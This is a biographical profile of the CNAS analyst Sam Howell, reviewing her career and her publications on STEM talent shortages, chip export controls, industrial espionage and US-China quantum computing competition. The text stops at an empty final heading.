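# Sam Howell: career and publications at the Center for a New American Security

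## Education, early jobs and roles at CNAS

Sam Howell is an American policy analyst who writes about technology and national security. In late 2022 she joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington that studies defence and foreign policy. There she has worked mainly on the supply of technical workers, US-China competition in quantum computing and, in 2026, biological data for training AI models. Some press reports call her Samantha Howell. The American football quarterback Sam Howell is a different person.

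### CNAS and its technology program

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has 45 to 50 full-time employees and had an operating budget of $13.6 million in fiscal year 2023. Howell worked in its Technology and National Security Program, which covers AI, biotechnology, digital infrastructure and quantum information science (the use of quantum physics for computing, communication and sensing). The program's stated purpose, in CNAS's *Technology & National Security*, is to help US and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China", which is the starting point for most of Howell's work.

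Individuals, corporations, foundations and governments pay for this research. CNAS publishes a yearly list of donors and accepts money only if it keeps full control of the content. It takes no positions as an institution, so the recommendations in Howell's papers are hers alone. Critics doubt that these conditions are enough. In its 2026 release *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, counted $1.42 million in gifts to CNAS from Pentagon contractors in 2024. Among think tanks that disclose their donors, only the Atlantic Council received more. Ben Freeman, who runs the Quincy Institute's work on the subject, argues that a think tank is less likely to criticise a contractor if doing so could end that contractor's funding.

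The funding closest to Howell's own field came from a foundation, Carnegie Corporation. Its *Center for a New American Security* describes a 24-month grant made in June 2022, which included a case study of quantum technology in US-China competition, and another made in June 2024 to extend that analysis. Neither description names Howell, but the first grant was due to end at about the time her main quantum report came out.

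In 2026, the Defense Department announced that it would limit its ties with CNAS and several similar institutions, according to *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks advocacy groups and think tanks. From that September, service members could no longer attend certain graduate-level programs and fellowships at these institutions.

Howell's titles at CNAS follow its research grades. Research assistant and research associate are the junior staff posts. CNAS (2025) hired one of each for its AI work in December 2025, alongside a senior fellow. Judging by the order in which Howell held the titles, associate fellow is the next step up. Fellows and senior fellows rank higher, and CNAS's job advertisement *Fellow/Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* offers those posts as three-year appointments. An "adjunct" is a part-time or outside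 affiliate, not a member of the resident staff.

Three terms recur in Howell's work from the start. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (Howell, 2023, *Technology Competition*). A dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications, and Lawfare (2023) describes quantum technologies as inherently dual-use. An export control is a government rule that limits which goods, software or knowledge people may sell or pass abroad. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) explains that the United States first designed its controls for items with an obvious military use, a description that AI and quantum computing do not fit neatly.

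### Education and early jobs

Howell's staff biography, CNAS's *Sam Howell*, lists a BA in bioethics and political science from Baylor University in Texas and an MA in security policy studies from the George Washington University in Washington. The Org's *Sam Howell*, an entry on a website of organisation charts, lists medical humanities instead of bioethics and gives the master's as "National Security Policy Studies". It also lists her as a student-athlete at Baylor from 2015 to 2019, which suggests she finished her first degree in about 2019. CNAS gives no dates for either degree, but its descriptions of them are more reliable.

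She began her career as a staff assistant on Capitol Hill, usually an entry-level job in a congressional office. She then researched counterterrorism at the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), which the University of Maryland hosts, and at George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs. She also worked as an intelligence analyst at a risk consulting firm in Washington. The Org identifies the firm as TD International and also lists a student consulting project at the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. CNAS's biography includes neither the firm's name nor the RAND project.

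Howell came to technology policy from terrorism research and intelligence analysis. Judging by their titles, these jobs had little to do with quantum computers or semiconductors, and she seems to have begun specializing in emerging technology at CNAS. Her bioethics degree is the one early sign of the interest in biology that returned in her writing in 2026.

### From research assistant to associate fellow

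Howell started at CNAS in November 2022, according to The Org. She was certainly there by February 2023, when the Voice of America report *US-China Tensions Over Alleged Spy Balloon, Ukraine Threaten Trade* (Xi, 2023) quoted her as a research assistant. Howell told investors to expect more restrictions on technology exports in the near term. She explained that many of the technologies are "dual use and inherently difficult to monitor", which left the Biden administration trying to protect security without stifling innovation and collaboration. *Sam Howell*, an undated contributor page at the national security law publication Lawfare, also lists her as a research assistant.

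CNAS promoted her to research associate soon afterwards. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, used that title when it discussed her 2023 paper on technical talent. She held the post full time until early 2024.

On 22 March 2024, CNAS (2024) announced that Howell was becoming an adjunct associate fellow. By then she was an analyst at the Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress created in 2021 to study the American war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 and draw lessons from it. She covered military operations and security force assistance, which means training, equipping and advising a partner country's army and police. According to The Org, she held the job from March to September 2024.

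She kept publishing through CNAS in these months. CNAS listed her as an adjunct expert on 19 April 2024, and she was still an adjunct on 28 May, when CNAS (2024) released *The Quest for Qubits*, her report on quantum computing. So she finished, and perhaps wrote, her longest work on the subject while she had another job.

She returned to the resident staff between late May and mid-November 2024, which fits the September date for the end of her commission work. On 12 November, The Quantum Insider's *Analyst Recommends New Administration Addresses Quantum in First 100 Days* (2024) called her an associate fellow, without the "adjunct", and on 25 November CNAS listed her among its resident experts. She was still an associate fellow in February 2025, when The Wire China (2025) quoted her on China's quantum ambitions.

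Her stated interests changed more slowly than her job titles. CNAS's speaker biography *Sam Howell*, from her months as an adjunct, listed quantum information science, semiconductors, the STEM workforce and ways of improving human performance with new technology. Almost two years later, on 9 March 2026, her biography in *AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure* (Holko, Wilbanks and Howell, 2026) listed biotechnology first, followed by quantum information science and human performance enhancement, and no longer included semiconductors or the STEM workforce.

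The new order matches what she was publishing. *America's Key to Biotechnology Leadership* (2026), her other article on biological data, had come out in Just Security on 13 February. But the change appears in only one biography, so it may not mean much. *Sam Howell*, Just Security's author page for the February article, still had the older list of interests in August 2026, and so did her CNAS biography in May.

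### Colleagues and co-authors

Howell has usually published alone. The largest joint work in her CNAS biography is a set of notes on the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI, which she wrote with eleven colleagues. Two outside specialists joined her for the March 2026 article on biological data. The people who matter most to her work are these:

- Vivek Chilukuri, a senior fellow, directs the Technology and National Security Program and announced her adjunct role in 2024. He also worked on the AI memorandum notes.
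- Paul Scharre, the first-named author of those notes, is CNAS's executive vice president and director of studies.
- Constanza Vidal Bustamante, another author of the notes, leads CNAS's research on quantum policy. She and the physicist John Burke carried on the work on quantum supply chains in a March 2026 report, Vidal Bustamante and Burke (2026), in *Quantum's Industrial Moment*.
- Bill Drexel, also an author of the notes, was a fellow who worked on Sino-American competition and AI, according to CNAS's *Bill Drexel*.
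- Janet Egan, who contributed to the notes as well, studies how governments can use policy on computing power to manage advanced AI, the field of Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. She came to CNAS from the Australian prime minister's department.
- Michael Depp, a research associate and co-author of the notes, worked on AI safety and stability, as Lawfare's *Michael Depp* describes.
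- Tim Fist, a former machine learning engineer, moved from a full-time post to an adjunct one on the same day as Howell. His subject was AI governance, in particular the security of the supply chain for AI computing.
- Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, was the third adjunct in that announcement. He studies how digital technology changes government and power.
- Michelle Holko, a scientist with a background in genomics and biosecurity, was the lead author of the March 2026 article. She is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and has advised the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US commission that published its final report in 2025.
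- John Wilbanks, the other co-author of that article, has spent his career on making scientific and health data easier to share. At the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, he led product work on Terra, a cloud platform for genomic analysis.
- Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, shares the credit with Howell for *Quantum Computing in US-China Competition*.

The remaining authors of the memorandum notes were Geoffrey Gertz, Caleb Withers, Noah Greene, Ruby Scanlon and Morgan Peirce.

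### Present position

Howell's position at the end of 2026 is unclear. CNAS still listed her among its resident experts on 18 September 2025, and the article of 9 March 2026 gave her title as associate fellow. Her CNAS biography had the same title in May 2026, but it is weaker evidence than the article because it seems not to have been updated for some time. The newest item under her recent publications was her November 2024 piece on quantum policy. The biography did not, however, label her "former", as CNAS does with people who have left. For example, CNAS's *Megan Lamberth* has the title "Former Associate Fellow".

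By 10 September 2026, Howell was on neither CNAS's list of resident experts nor its list of adjunct experts. In December 2026, the research team in CNAS's program description included adjuncts but not Howell. She was also missing from the list of resident experts that accompanies *Sovereign Agents*, a CNAS report on AI agents. Of the twelve people who wrote the notes on the AI memorandum, five were on neither September list: Howell, Drexel, Depp, Greene and Peirce.

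Howell's absence from CNAS's lists could mean that she has left, but it doesn't prove it, because the lists are sometimes inconsistent. In December 2026, Ruby Scanlon was a resident expert in one list and an adjunct in the other, and Elika Somani, a fellow on the program's team, was missing from the resident list. Web and news searches that month found no later post for Howell. Her last known title with a firm date is associate fellow, in March 2026.

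## Technical talent, export controls and industrial espionage

Howell's main work on technical talent is *Technology Competition: A Battle for Brains*, which CNAS published on 24 July 2023. In it, she asks whether the United States has the STEM talent to build, scale and commercialise emerging technologies, and whether its ways of training and recruiting people can meet demand. She concludes that the country has worrying gaps and could fall behind China and other competitors. She defines STEM talent broadly, as everyone in a science or engineering occupation, from technicians without degrees to researchers with doctorates.

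The paper grew out of a Technology Policy Lab, a CNAS working group of experts from universities, industry and the policy world. The Lab focused on America's domestic talent pool and was funded by the Markle Foundation, according to a companion article (Kelley, 2023). CNAS writes in a summary quoted by OODA Loop that Howell's recommendations build on the Lab's discussions about "creating a more inclusive labor market in the technology sector". This is why she looks for new workers mainly among Americans the industry has overlooked: minority communities, people without college degrees and people outside the big cities.

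### The evidence in "A Battle for Brains"

Howell examines quantum technology, semiconductors and critical minerals, which are raw materials for batteries, electronics and weapons. She chose these industries because they matter to national security and together need workers at every level of education.

A week after the paper came out, Howell applied the argument to quantum computing alone in the *Foreign Policy* article "The United States' Quantum Talent Shortage Is a National Security Vulnerability" (2023). In December 2021, US job postings for quantum computing experts outnumbered qualified graduates by three to one. McKinsey expected companies to fill fewer than half of US quantum computing jobs by 2025 unless something changed. Training a new expert can take up to ten years after high school.

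Chipmakers had 20,000 vacancies at the end of 2022, and Howell cites a forecast that they would be short of 300,000 engineers and nearly 90,000 technicians by 2030. The CHIPS and Science Act, which put about $52 billion into the US chip industry, was adding to demand because new plants would need 70,000 to 90,000 more workers by 2025 for their most critical jobs alone. Students were losing interest. At the Rochester Institute of Technology, enrolment in an undergraduate programme on chip design and manufacture had dropped from 50 to 10 since the mid-1980s.

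In a survey, 71% of mining executives said a lack of talent was holding back production. US universities awarded only 327 degrees in mining and mineral engineering in 2020. The United States had 15 mining schools, compared with 44 mining engineering programmes in China.

Howell traces part of the problem to schooling. In the 2018 PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, the United States ranked 18th in science and 37th in mathematics out of 77 countries. Schools with many poor or minority students have fewer well-qualified STEM teachers, and small and rural high schools offer fewer advanced courses. Fewer than 40% of university students who intend to major in a STEM subject finish a STEM degree.

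Immigration has long filled some of the gap. About 77% of the foreign students who earned STEM doctorates at US universities between 2000 and 2015 still lived there in 2017. Howell warns that visa rules are eroding this advantage. Among US-trained foreign AI PhD students who left the country after graduating, 60% said that visa problems and similar obstacles strongly influenced their decision. Other countries are competing for the same people. From 2016 to 2019, the number of Indian students on STEM master's courses rose by 182% in Canada and fell by 38% in the United States.

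The paper explains why retraining workers from other fields won't close the gap in the chip industry. They can most easily retrain for design and software jobs, which pay well and allow remote work, but where demand for workers is lowest. The worst shortages are of technicians and process engineers in the factories, where pay is lower and the work less flexible, so an experienced chip designer who could learn a factory job probably wouldn't want one.

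China has produced more STEM doctorates than the United States since the mid-2000s, but its population is ageing, it admits few immigrants and its rural schools are poor. Howell adds that its population could fall by nearly 50% by 2050. The date looks like a mistake, because the study she cites forecasts populations to 2100 and such a large fall within 27 years is hard to believe.

### What Howell recommended

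Howell praises several existing programmes, including Purdue University's semiconductor degrees and Samsung's paid apprenticeships. She concedes that nobody yet knows how well such programmes work in the long run, so she first asks for an evaluation.

| Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Technology organisations and universities | Recruit independent researchers to measure which training programmes work and publish the results |
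| Universities | Design degrees with companies in a specific industry, such as quantum computing |
| Universities | Share clean rooms, equipment and expertise with community colleges, technical schools and high schools |
| Technology companies | Offer free science festivals, camps and careers days with local organisations |
| Technology companies | Fund scholarships and internships on industry-specific degrees, and advise on the courses |
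| Technology companies | Keep retraining workers, and add apprenticeships and short courses for people without degrees |
| Technology companies, with state and local governments | Recruit and train in rural areas, especially in the South and Midwest |
| Department of Labor | Run an online job-matching platform for each critical technology |
| Senior officials and the Office of Personnel Management | Promote vocational training, and advise federal employers on how technical qualifications fit their pay grades |

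Most of this depends on the goodwill of companies and universities. Howell gives no costs and asks Congress for no new law.

Howell's biggest omission is immigration. She cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called immigration reform a "national security imperative", but none of her recommendations concerns visas, probably because the Lab focuses on domestic talent. Yet immigration may be the quickest way to add talent in quantum technology, where she says most of the existing talent lives outside the United States.

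### The dispute over a STEM shortage

Some economists doubt that the United States has a general shortage of STEM workers. The usual test is whether wages in those jobs are rising faster than elsewhere, as they should if employers can't find enough people. Many vacancies may only mean that employers are offering too little. Howell reports that STEM workers earn more than other workers and are less often unemployed, but she doesn't show that their pay is rising unusually fast.

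Some of her numbers are also weaker than they look. The projection that the country needs about 34% more STEM graduates a year comes from a 2012 report by presidential advisers. Her figure of about 221,000 miners who will retire or need replacing by 2029 seems to come from a 2014 briefing. The 20,000 semiconductor vacancies in 2022 were real, but the shortfall of almost 390,000 workers was a forecast. Other evidence comes from surveys of executives, whose companies benefit from a larger pool of applicants.

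Howell refers to a national "STEM talent shortage", but her best evidence concerns particular jobs. A surplus of graduates in one science doesn't help a chip factory that lacks process engineers, and higher wages can't quickly produce quantum engineers if each takes ten years to train. Gehlhaus, a workforce researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in The Hill that good policy depends on knowing whether shortages exist, and that one approach won't suit every group of workers. Gehlhaus's argument supports Howell's industry-by-industry method more than her broad conclusion that there is a national shortage.

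Howell's case is weakest on chip factories, where she finds the worst shortages. If those jobs go unfilled because they pay less and are less flexible, the obvious remedy is to improve them. She suggests help with student loans but doesn't ask chipmakers to raise wages.

The large technology layoffs of the time raised similar doubts. Kelley's companion article, *The State of U.S. Technology Talent*, attributes the layoffs to volatile markets and argues that the US economy still faces a long-term shortage of technical talent.

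### Talent policy since 2023

Official bodies soon made similar arguments. The National Science Board's *The Skilled Technical Workforce* (2024) warned of a STEM "talent crisis" and said the quickest way to start addressing it was to train more skilled workers without bachelor's degrees. The National Academies' *United States Needs New Strategy to Recruit and Retain STEM Talent* (2024) addressed the subject on which Howell had made no recommendation. It urged a government-wide strategy, based on a study of programmes that attract and keep foreign talent. CNAS writers made the case too, and an October 2024 digest from CNAS (2024) included an article calling for high-skilled immigration reform.

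*America's Advantages* (Kennedy, 2025) notes that Congress authorised more money for federal research agencies in the CHIPS and Science Act but then appropriated far less. This matters to Howell's argument because she lists well-funded science among the reasons foreign researchers prefer the United States to China. Total US spending on research and development still reached about $1.009 trillion in 2024, or 3.4% of the economy, with businesses doing three-quarters of the work. AAU, an association of research universities, takes these figures from the National Science Board's 2026 report and warns that the country is neither producing nor welcoming enough talent to sustain such an economy.

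Howell mentions at the start of her paper that machines may replace some workers, but she leaves the effect of automation on the demand for talent to other studies. If AI reduces the number of entry-level computing jobs, the sceptics will have a point about that field, though chip factories and mines could still be short of workers.

### Export controls

Training people takes years, but Washington could restrict what China bought much faster. Howell was commenting on these restrictions in the press before her talent paper came out. The United States limited sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In February 2023, Howell forecast further restrictions to Xi, and the United States tightened the rules that October. Her prediction was fairly safe, since the controls were new and officials had to keep up with a fast-moving industry. In a response to the October 2023 rules, CNAS (2023)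 described an "ongoing balancing act" between closing loopholes and limiting the cost to US companies and allies.

In August 2025, the Trump administration also decided to loosen export controls by letting Nvidia and AMD sell a range of advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a 15% payment to the US government, as Lawfare's *Export Controls* (2025) discusses. That month, a digest from CNAS (2025) included a warning that smuggling was probably already significantly damaging the controls.

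Howell also told Voice of America in February 2023 that Japanese and South Korean companies were reluctant to give up the Chinese market, and that South Korea in particular feared retaliation from Beijing (Widakuswara, 2023, *US, Japan, South Korea Launch Forum to Cut Off Chips to China*). Their cooperation matters because the United States can't control the chip supply chain alone. According to a Lab paper CNAS published that June, the 2022 controls needed support from Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for dual-use export controls, was little help because it works by consensus and Russia is a member.

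Howell was right to expect slow progress. Pomeroy (2024) reported in *Is This the Biggest Industrial Espionage Campaign in History?* that US officials were still asking Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their controls further in November 2024. The officials wanted companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to cut back on servicing their machines in China.

### Industrial espionage

Howell's CNAS biography lists that article as her own work, but the journalist Ross Pomeroy wrote it as a news feature for the website Freethink. Howell is one of the experts he quotes.

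The main example in Freethink's *Is this the biggest industrial espionage campaign in history?* is a theft from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. After China made such chips a national priority in 2016, it spent $5 billion to create a manufacturer, Fujian Jinhua, which lacked the expertise to make advanced ones. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, hired three people from Micron's subsidiary in Taiwan. Prosecutors valued the stolen confidential information at between $400 million and $8.75 billion. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, but in 2024 a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua for lack of evidence.

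Howell told Freethink there was "no doubt" that China's efforts to acquire trade secrets had intensified after the US controls on chips and machinery. This is plausible, because a company that can't buy a technology has more reason to steal it. Her evidence is a marked rise in lawsuits by US companies against Chinese ones, plus what she calls anecdotal reports from chipmakers of unprecedented attempts at theft.

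Neither settles the matter. Companies may have become more willing to sue, and James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies points out in the same article that most hacking goes unnoticed. The Micron case also began years before the controls. The article reports a 1,300% rise in the FBI's China-related counterintelligence cases, but that count starts in 2014. The controls may well have added to a campaign that was already growing, but "no doubt" is too strong.

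Howell also explained why the chip industry matters to ordinary Americans. A few East Asian economies dominate it, and she said the United States lacked the "infrastructure, capacity, and expertise" to replace them if it lost access. Chip shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic had raised prices and put people out of work. In her view, a war or natural disaster in Asia would do far more damage. She made the same case for domestic expertise in "A Battle for Brains".

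Hiring skilled people is also a way to steal secrets, as the Micron case shows. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, Tromblay (2025) calls insiders the most damaging channel of Chinese espionage and includes the Thousand Talents Program among the schemes involved. Howell's 2023 paper had described that programme only as a way to bring Chinese experts home. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) accepts tighter controls in sensitive dual-use fields but warns against abandoning openness, because the United States has gained so much from Chinese students and researchers who stayed. A survey cited by Howell lends Simon some support, since more than 85% of Chinese STEM doctoral students at US universities intended to stay.

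## Quantum computing and competition with China

Howell has written more about quantum computing than about any other subject. She began about two months after joining CNAS, with *The China-US Quantum Race*, published in The Diplomat on 13 January 2023. Chinese researchers had just claimed to have an algorithm that could break public-key encryption, which protects email, online banking and much government communication. "Accurate or not", Howell wrote, the claim was a reminder that surprising breakthroughs could come soon, and the Biden administration had to do more to protect the American lead.

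### How a quantum computer could break encryption

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Qubits can also be entangled, meaning that measurements of them agree in ways that separate bits can't reproduce. Howell attributes a quantum computer's power to these two properties in her Foreign Policy article on talent. Measuring the qubits gives only one result, so the common description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once is misleading. Programmers have to arrange the calculation so that wrong answers tend to cancel out, and they know how to do that only for certain problems.

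Factoring is one of them. RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In the widely used RSA-2048, the product is more than 600 digits long. Anyone may know it, but only the key's owner should know the primes. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to work them out. People in the field have had to deal with the consequences for national security ever since, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What National Security Leaders Need to Know About Quantum Computing*.

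Shor's method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four numbers come round again. Since the fourth power leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 must be a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15 by itself, so each must contain one of its prime factors: 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one simply tries another.)

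An ordinary computer can quickly find shared factors, even for enormous numbers, but for a 600-digit number it can't work out in any reasonable time how long the pattern of remainders takes to repeat. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a superposition of a vast number of powers, and the way these combine reveals the length of the repeating pattern.

### The Chinese claim and Howell's first proposals

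The claim that prompted Howell's article was wrong. It came from a December 2022 paper in which researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions said their method could break RSA-2048. Other experts eventually debunked it, as The Wire China recounts. Scott Aaronson, who directs the quantum information center at the University of Texas, called it "one of the most actively misleading" quantum computing papers he had seen in 25 years. Howell was right to hedge, but this false claim is poor evidence that a breakthrough is near.

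Howell cited other evidence of Chinese progress. The technology company Baidu had unveiled its first quantum computer in August 2022, China was operating several quantum satellites, and its scientists had allegedly built a radar that could detect stealth aircraft. She judged that the United States led in quantum computing and sensing, while China led in quantum communications and held more patents. Both countries were held back by qubits that noise easily disturbs, immature programming tools and a shortage of experts.

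In The Diplomat, she asked the Biden administration to expand quantum research with European allies, using its agreements with France, Switzerland and Denmark as models. Closer ties would make joint trade restrictions easier to arrange later, which mattered because Washington was struggling to win allies' support for its chip controls. She also wanted the government to tell companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft about foreign threats, so they could choose research partners carefully and guard against theft.

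### The case against early export controls

In October 2022, Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said he would bet that new restrictions on quantum technology were coming. Howell (2023) responded in *To Restrict, or Not to Restrict, That Is the Quantum Question* that controls might be necessary one day, but that imposing them at the time would do more harm than good.

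She went through the ways of designing them and found a flaw in each:

- **Named buyers.** The Entity List, which restricts exports to particular organisations, didn't cover subsidiaries unless they were listed too. The Chinese facial recognition company SenseTime had reportedly used its own subsidiaries to buy advanced US chips.
- **Military uses.** Nobody could predict which quantum technologies would have immediate defence applications, or easily separate those from peaceful ones.
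- **Whole machines.** China boasted of a 24-qubit computer, but Howell expected useful machines to need up to a million qubits. There was little worth restricting yet.
- **Components.** Developers were pursuing at least 12 designs, or "modalities", with few parts in common. Superconducting qubits need helium dilution refrigerators, which cool them almost to absolute zero, while trapped-ion machines need high-quality lasers. Blocking sales of refrigerators could cripple China's programme or make no difference, depending on which design won.

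The United States and China were each other's top collaborators in quantum research, and Howell also argued that cutting those ties could slow US innovation and leave Washington knowing less about China's work. She instead suggested making investors report their investments in Chinese quantum companies and paying an organisation to map the supply chain continuously. Officials would then have a better idea of what to restrict if restrictions became necessary.

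In May 2024, the US Commerce Department added 22 Chinese quantum organisations to the Entity List, including the company Origin Quantum and the University of Science and Technology of China. A broader export rule that September required companies to report new, but not existing, employees from "countries of concern" who had access to controlled quantum technology. According to War on the Rocks, this gave companies a reason to stop hiring such people, which is a problem for a field short of experts.

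Huber (2024), in *Technology Controls to Contain China’s Quantum Ambitions Are Here*, called the controls neither effective nor desirable. Days after the May listing, Origin Quantum announced that it could produce an essential component at home, ending its reliance on a Japanese supplier. ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base*, an interview with Howell's colleague Vidal Bustamante, reports that restrictions on dilution refrigerators had a larger effect, helping spur China to go from no cryogenic suppliers to more than the rest of the world combined in two years.

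This is good evidence for Howell's view that the controls came too early, although she had worried mostly about damage to US research and start-ups rather than about China learning to make the parts itself. It isn't conclusive, because China was already trying to become self-sufficient, and a refrigerator developed with Origin Quantum's help was still less sophisticated than the leading Finnish manufacturer's.

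Not everyone at CNAS shared her caution. In January 2025, CNAS published a call for the new administration to close gaps in the quantum controls. Howell herself had already stopped arguing for delay by November 2024, when she wrote that allies needed a way to align the controls they were introducing.

### The Quad paper

In *The Quad's quantum leap*, written for a September 2023 dialogue organised by the Australian National University, Howell also argued for working with allies in the Indo-Pacific. She complained that the Quad, a partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, had not taken its cooperation on quantum technology beyond broad joint statements.

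The Quad already had a fellowship that sponsored 100 graduate students a year from the four countries to study in the United States. Howell wanted to expand it, especially in subjects useful for quantum computing, and to let students go to the other three countries as well. She also proposed a joint strategy for funding every leading type of quantum computer. Superconducting qubits and trapped ions had progressed furthest, but machines based on neutral atoms or light could still overtake them. Finally, she wanted the Quad's business forum to discuss technical standards and export controls at its autumn 2023 meeting. Her notes show that she was still checking sources on 21 November, so the paper came out very late for that meeting, if not after it.

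Howell wrote in this paper, as she had in The Diplomat, that the quantum computing market could be worth $1 trillion by 2035. The figure comes from a 2020 article on a consulting industry website, which is weak evidence for such a large number.

### "The Quest for Qubits"

CNAS released Howell's main report on the subject, *The Quest for Qubits*, on 28 May 2024. It covers how quantum computers work, the state of research, the barriers to progress and the competition with China. Howell concludes that the United States needs a long-term strategy to keep its advantage and to make sure the technology develops in line with American values. CNAS listed her main recommendations:

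- review the whole quantum supply chain for weak points, and look for additional suppliers in a range of regions;
- use financial incentives and the Tech Hubs Program, a federal scheme for regional industries, to produce the most sensitive components in the United States;
- pay the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry body, to keep watch on American and foreign supply chains;
- have Congress set up a national centre for quantum education and workforce development;
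- arrange training and research exchanges with quantum centres in allied countries.

The supply chain proposals develop the mapping idea from her Lawfare article. The education centre is more ambitious than anything in "A Battle for Brains", which didn't ask Congress for any new laws. The idea wasn't hers alone, as in February 2024 the National Science Foundation had sponsored a workshop on the benefits and difficulties of such a centre. *Outcomes from a workshop on a national center for quantum education* describes the workshop.

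The technology had improved quickly in the year before the report. CNAS's *How Policymakers Can Advance American Quantum Technology Leadership in 2024* (2024), a commentary that shares several arguments with Howell's signed work, lists the first system with more than 1,000 qubits and the first circuit with logical qubits. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that work together to correct errors. Error correction matters as much as the number of qubits, because a long calculation such as Shor's algorithm fails if errors build up faster than the machine can correct them.

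Qubit counts can mislead. China's best-known quantum computer, Origin Quantum's 72-qubit Wukong, went online in January 2024, but Brian Siegelwax, who has tested more than a hundred quantum platforms and tools, found that it had higher error rates and fewer connections between qubits than other systems. In July 2024, Howell discussed American and Chinese strengths and weaknesses, and China's drive for self-sufficiency, with Bonnie Glaser on the German Marshall Fund podcast *Quantum Computing in US-China Competition*.

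Comparing the two countries' spending is even harder. Howell wrote in November 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party puts "dramatically more" public money into quantum research than the United States does. In 2022 the consultancy McKinsey had estimated China's commitments at $15.3 billion and America's at $1.9 billion. But estimates of this size probably include a reported $10 billion for a national laboratory in Hefei, although the provincial government put the first phase of construction at less than $1 billion. Researchers at RAND suspected a translation error. Lu Chaoyang, a physicist at the laboratory, told New Scientist in 2021 that Google alone might be spending more than all of China.

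*The Quantum Competition* (2026), by SCSP, a US group that studies technology competition, puts public funding at about $15 billion for China and $6 billion for the United States. Its figure for China is so close to McKinsey's that it may have the same problem. China may well spend more public money, but "dramatically more" is an overstatement. SCSP also concludes that the United States still has a slight but shrinking lead.

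### The first 100 days

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Howell set out what he should do in his first 100 days. In Just Security's *The Trump Administration Must Make Quantum Technology a Priority*, she asked him to:

- fund The Bloch, a quantum hub covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, which had received $500,000 but missed out on a $504 million round of federal awards;
- press Congress to renew the National Quantum Initiative Act, the 2018 law that organised federal quantum research;
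- create an international body for allies to work together on quantum research, supply chains, training, standards and regulation.

The requests were more specific than those in *The Quest for Qubits*, and two were for the government to continue something it had started. The proposed international body was the most ambitious request. The United States had signed agreements with individual countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia, but Howell noted that no comprehensive framework brought them together.

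Howell discussed encryption again in February 2025, after another Chinese paper had caused alarm. Researchers at Shanghai University had used a Canadian quantum computer to attack several encryption algorithms. Howell told The Wire China that code-breaking was "definitely the threat that is most concerning" of all China's quantum ambitions. The publication found no sign that China was close to achieving it. The Shanghai attack did nothing that ordinary computers couldn't do, and it targeted symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a secret key, so it had little bearing on the public-key encryption that Howell was worried about.

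Her last known quantum publication is a September 2025 digest, CNAS's *Sharper* (2025), which she compiled with Charles Horn.

### Is it a race?

Howell's quantum articles nearly all describe a race that the United States must win. Several specialists disagree with this framing. Elsa Kania, another CNAS affiliate, compares the competition to "multiple marathons, all on different routes", of unknown length. She warns that treating the field as a security matter disrupts academic work and increases secrecy, which makes China's capabilities easier to misjudge. Huber argues that the United States and Europe still have a lot to learn from China and will have little leverage over it if the two supply chains separate completely.

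Olivier Ezratty, who wrote a book on quantum technologies, says that American consultants and others exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify more investment at home. Big American announcements also alarm people in China who are trying to keep up, according to The Diplomat (2025). A Hoover Institution report supports the goal of democracies winning, but calls it a "category error" to treat the competition too rigidly as a two-horse race, because that could lead Washington to spend money on the wrong things.

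Howell supports racing mainly because the winner would gain advantages that are hard to reverse. The winning country could break other countries' encryption before they had effective defences, build expertise that rivals would need years to match, and shape the standards and rules for everyone else. Her example is 5G, where Chinese companies connect 80% of the world's devices and maintain 70% of its base stations. She thinks countries can race and still cooperate, since "no single country holds all of the keys to the quantum puzzle", but by late 2024 the partners she had in mind were allies.

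The 5G comparison is weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies won that market with finished products, whereas nobody yet knows which type of quantum computer will work at scale. Encryption is also an odd reason to race, because a country can protect itself from quantum computers with new encryption methods that run on ordinary ones. The US government published its first standards for these methods in 2024. Losing the race would still harm the US if China had already collected secret messages and could decrypt them later, but the best protection is to switch to the new encryption quickly.

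Howell's 2023 article on export controls is more persuasive than her November 2024 article because in it she takes the costs of competition seriously. She explained in 2023 what the United States gained from research with China, but she doesn't mention those gains in the later article.

### What has happened since

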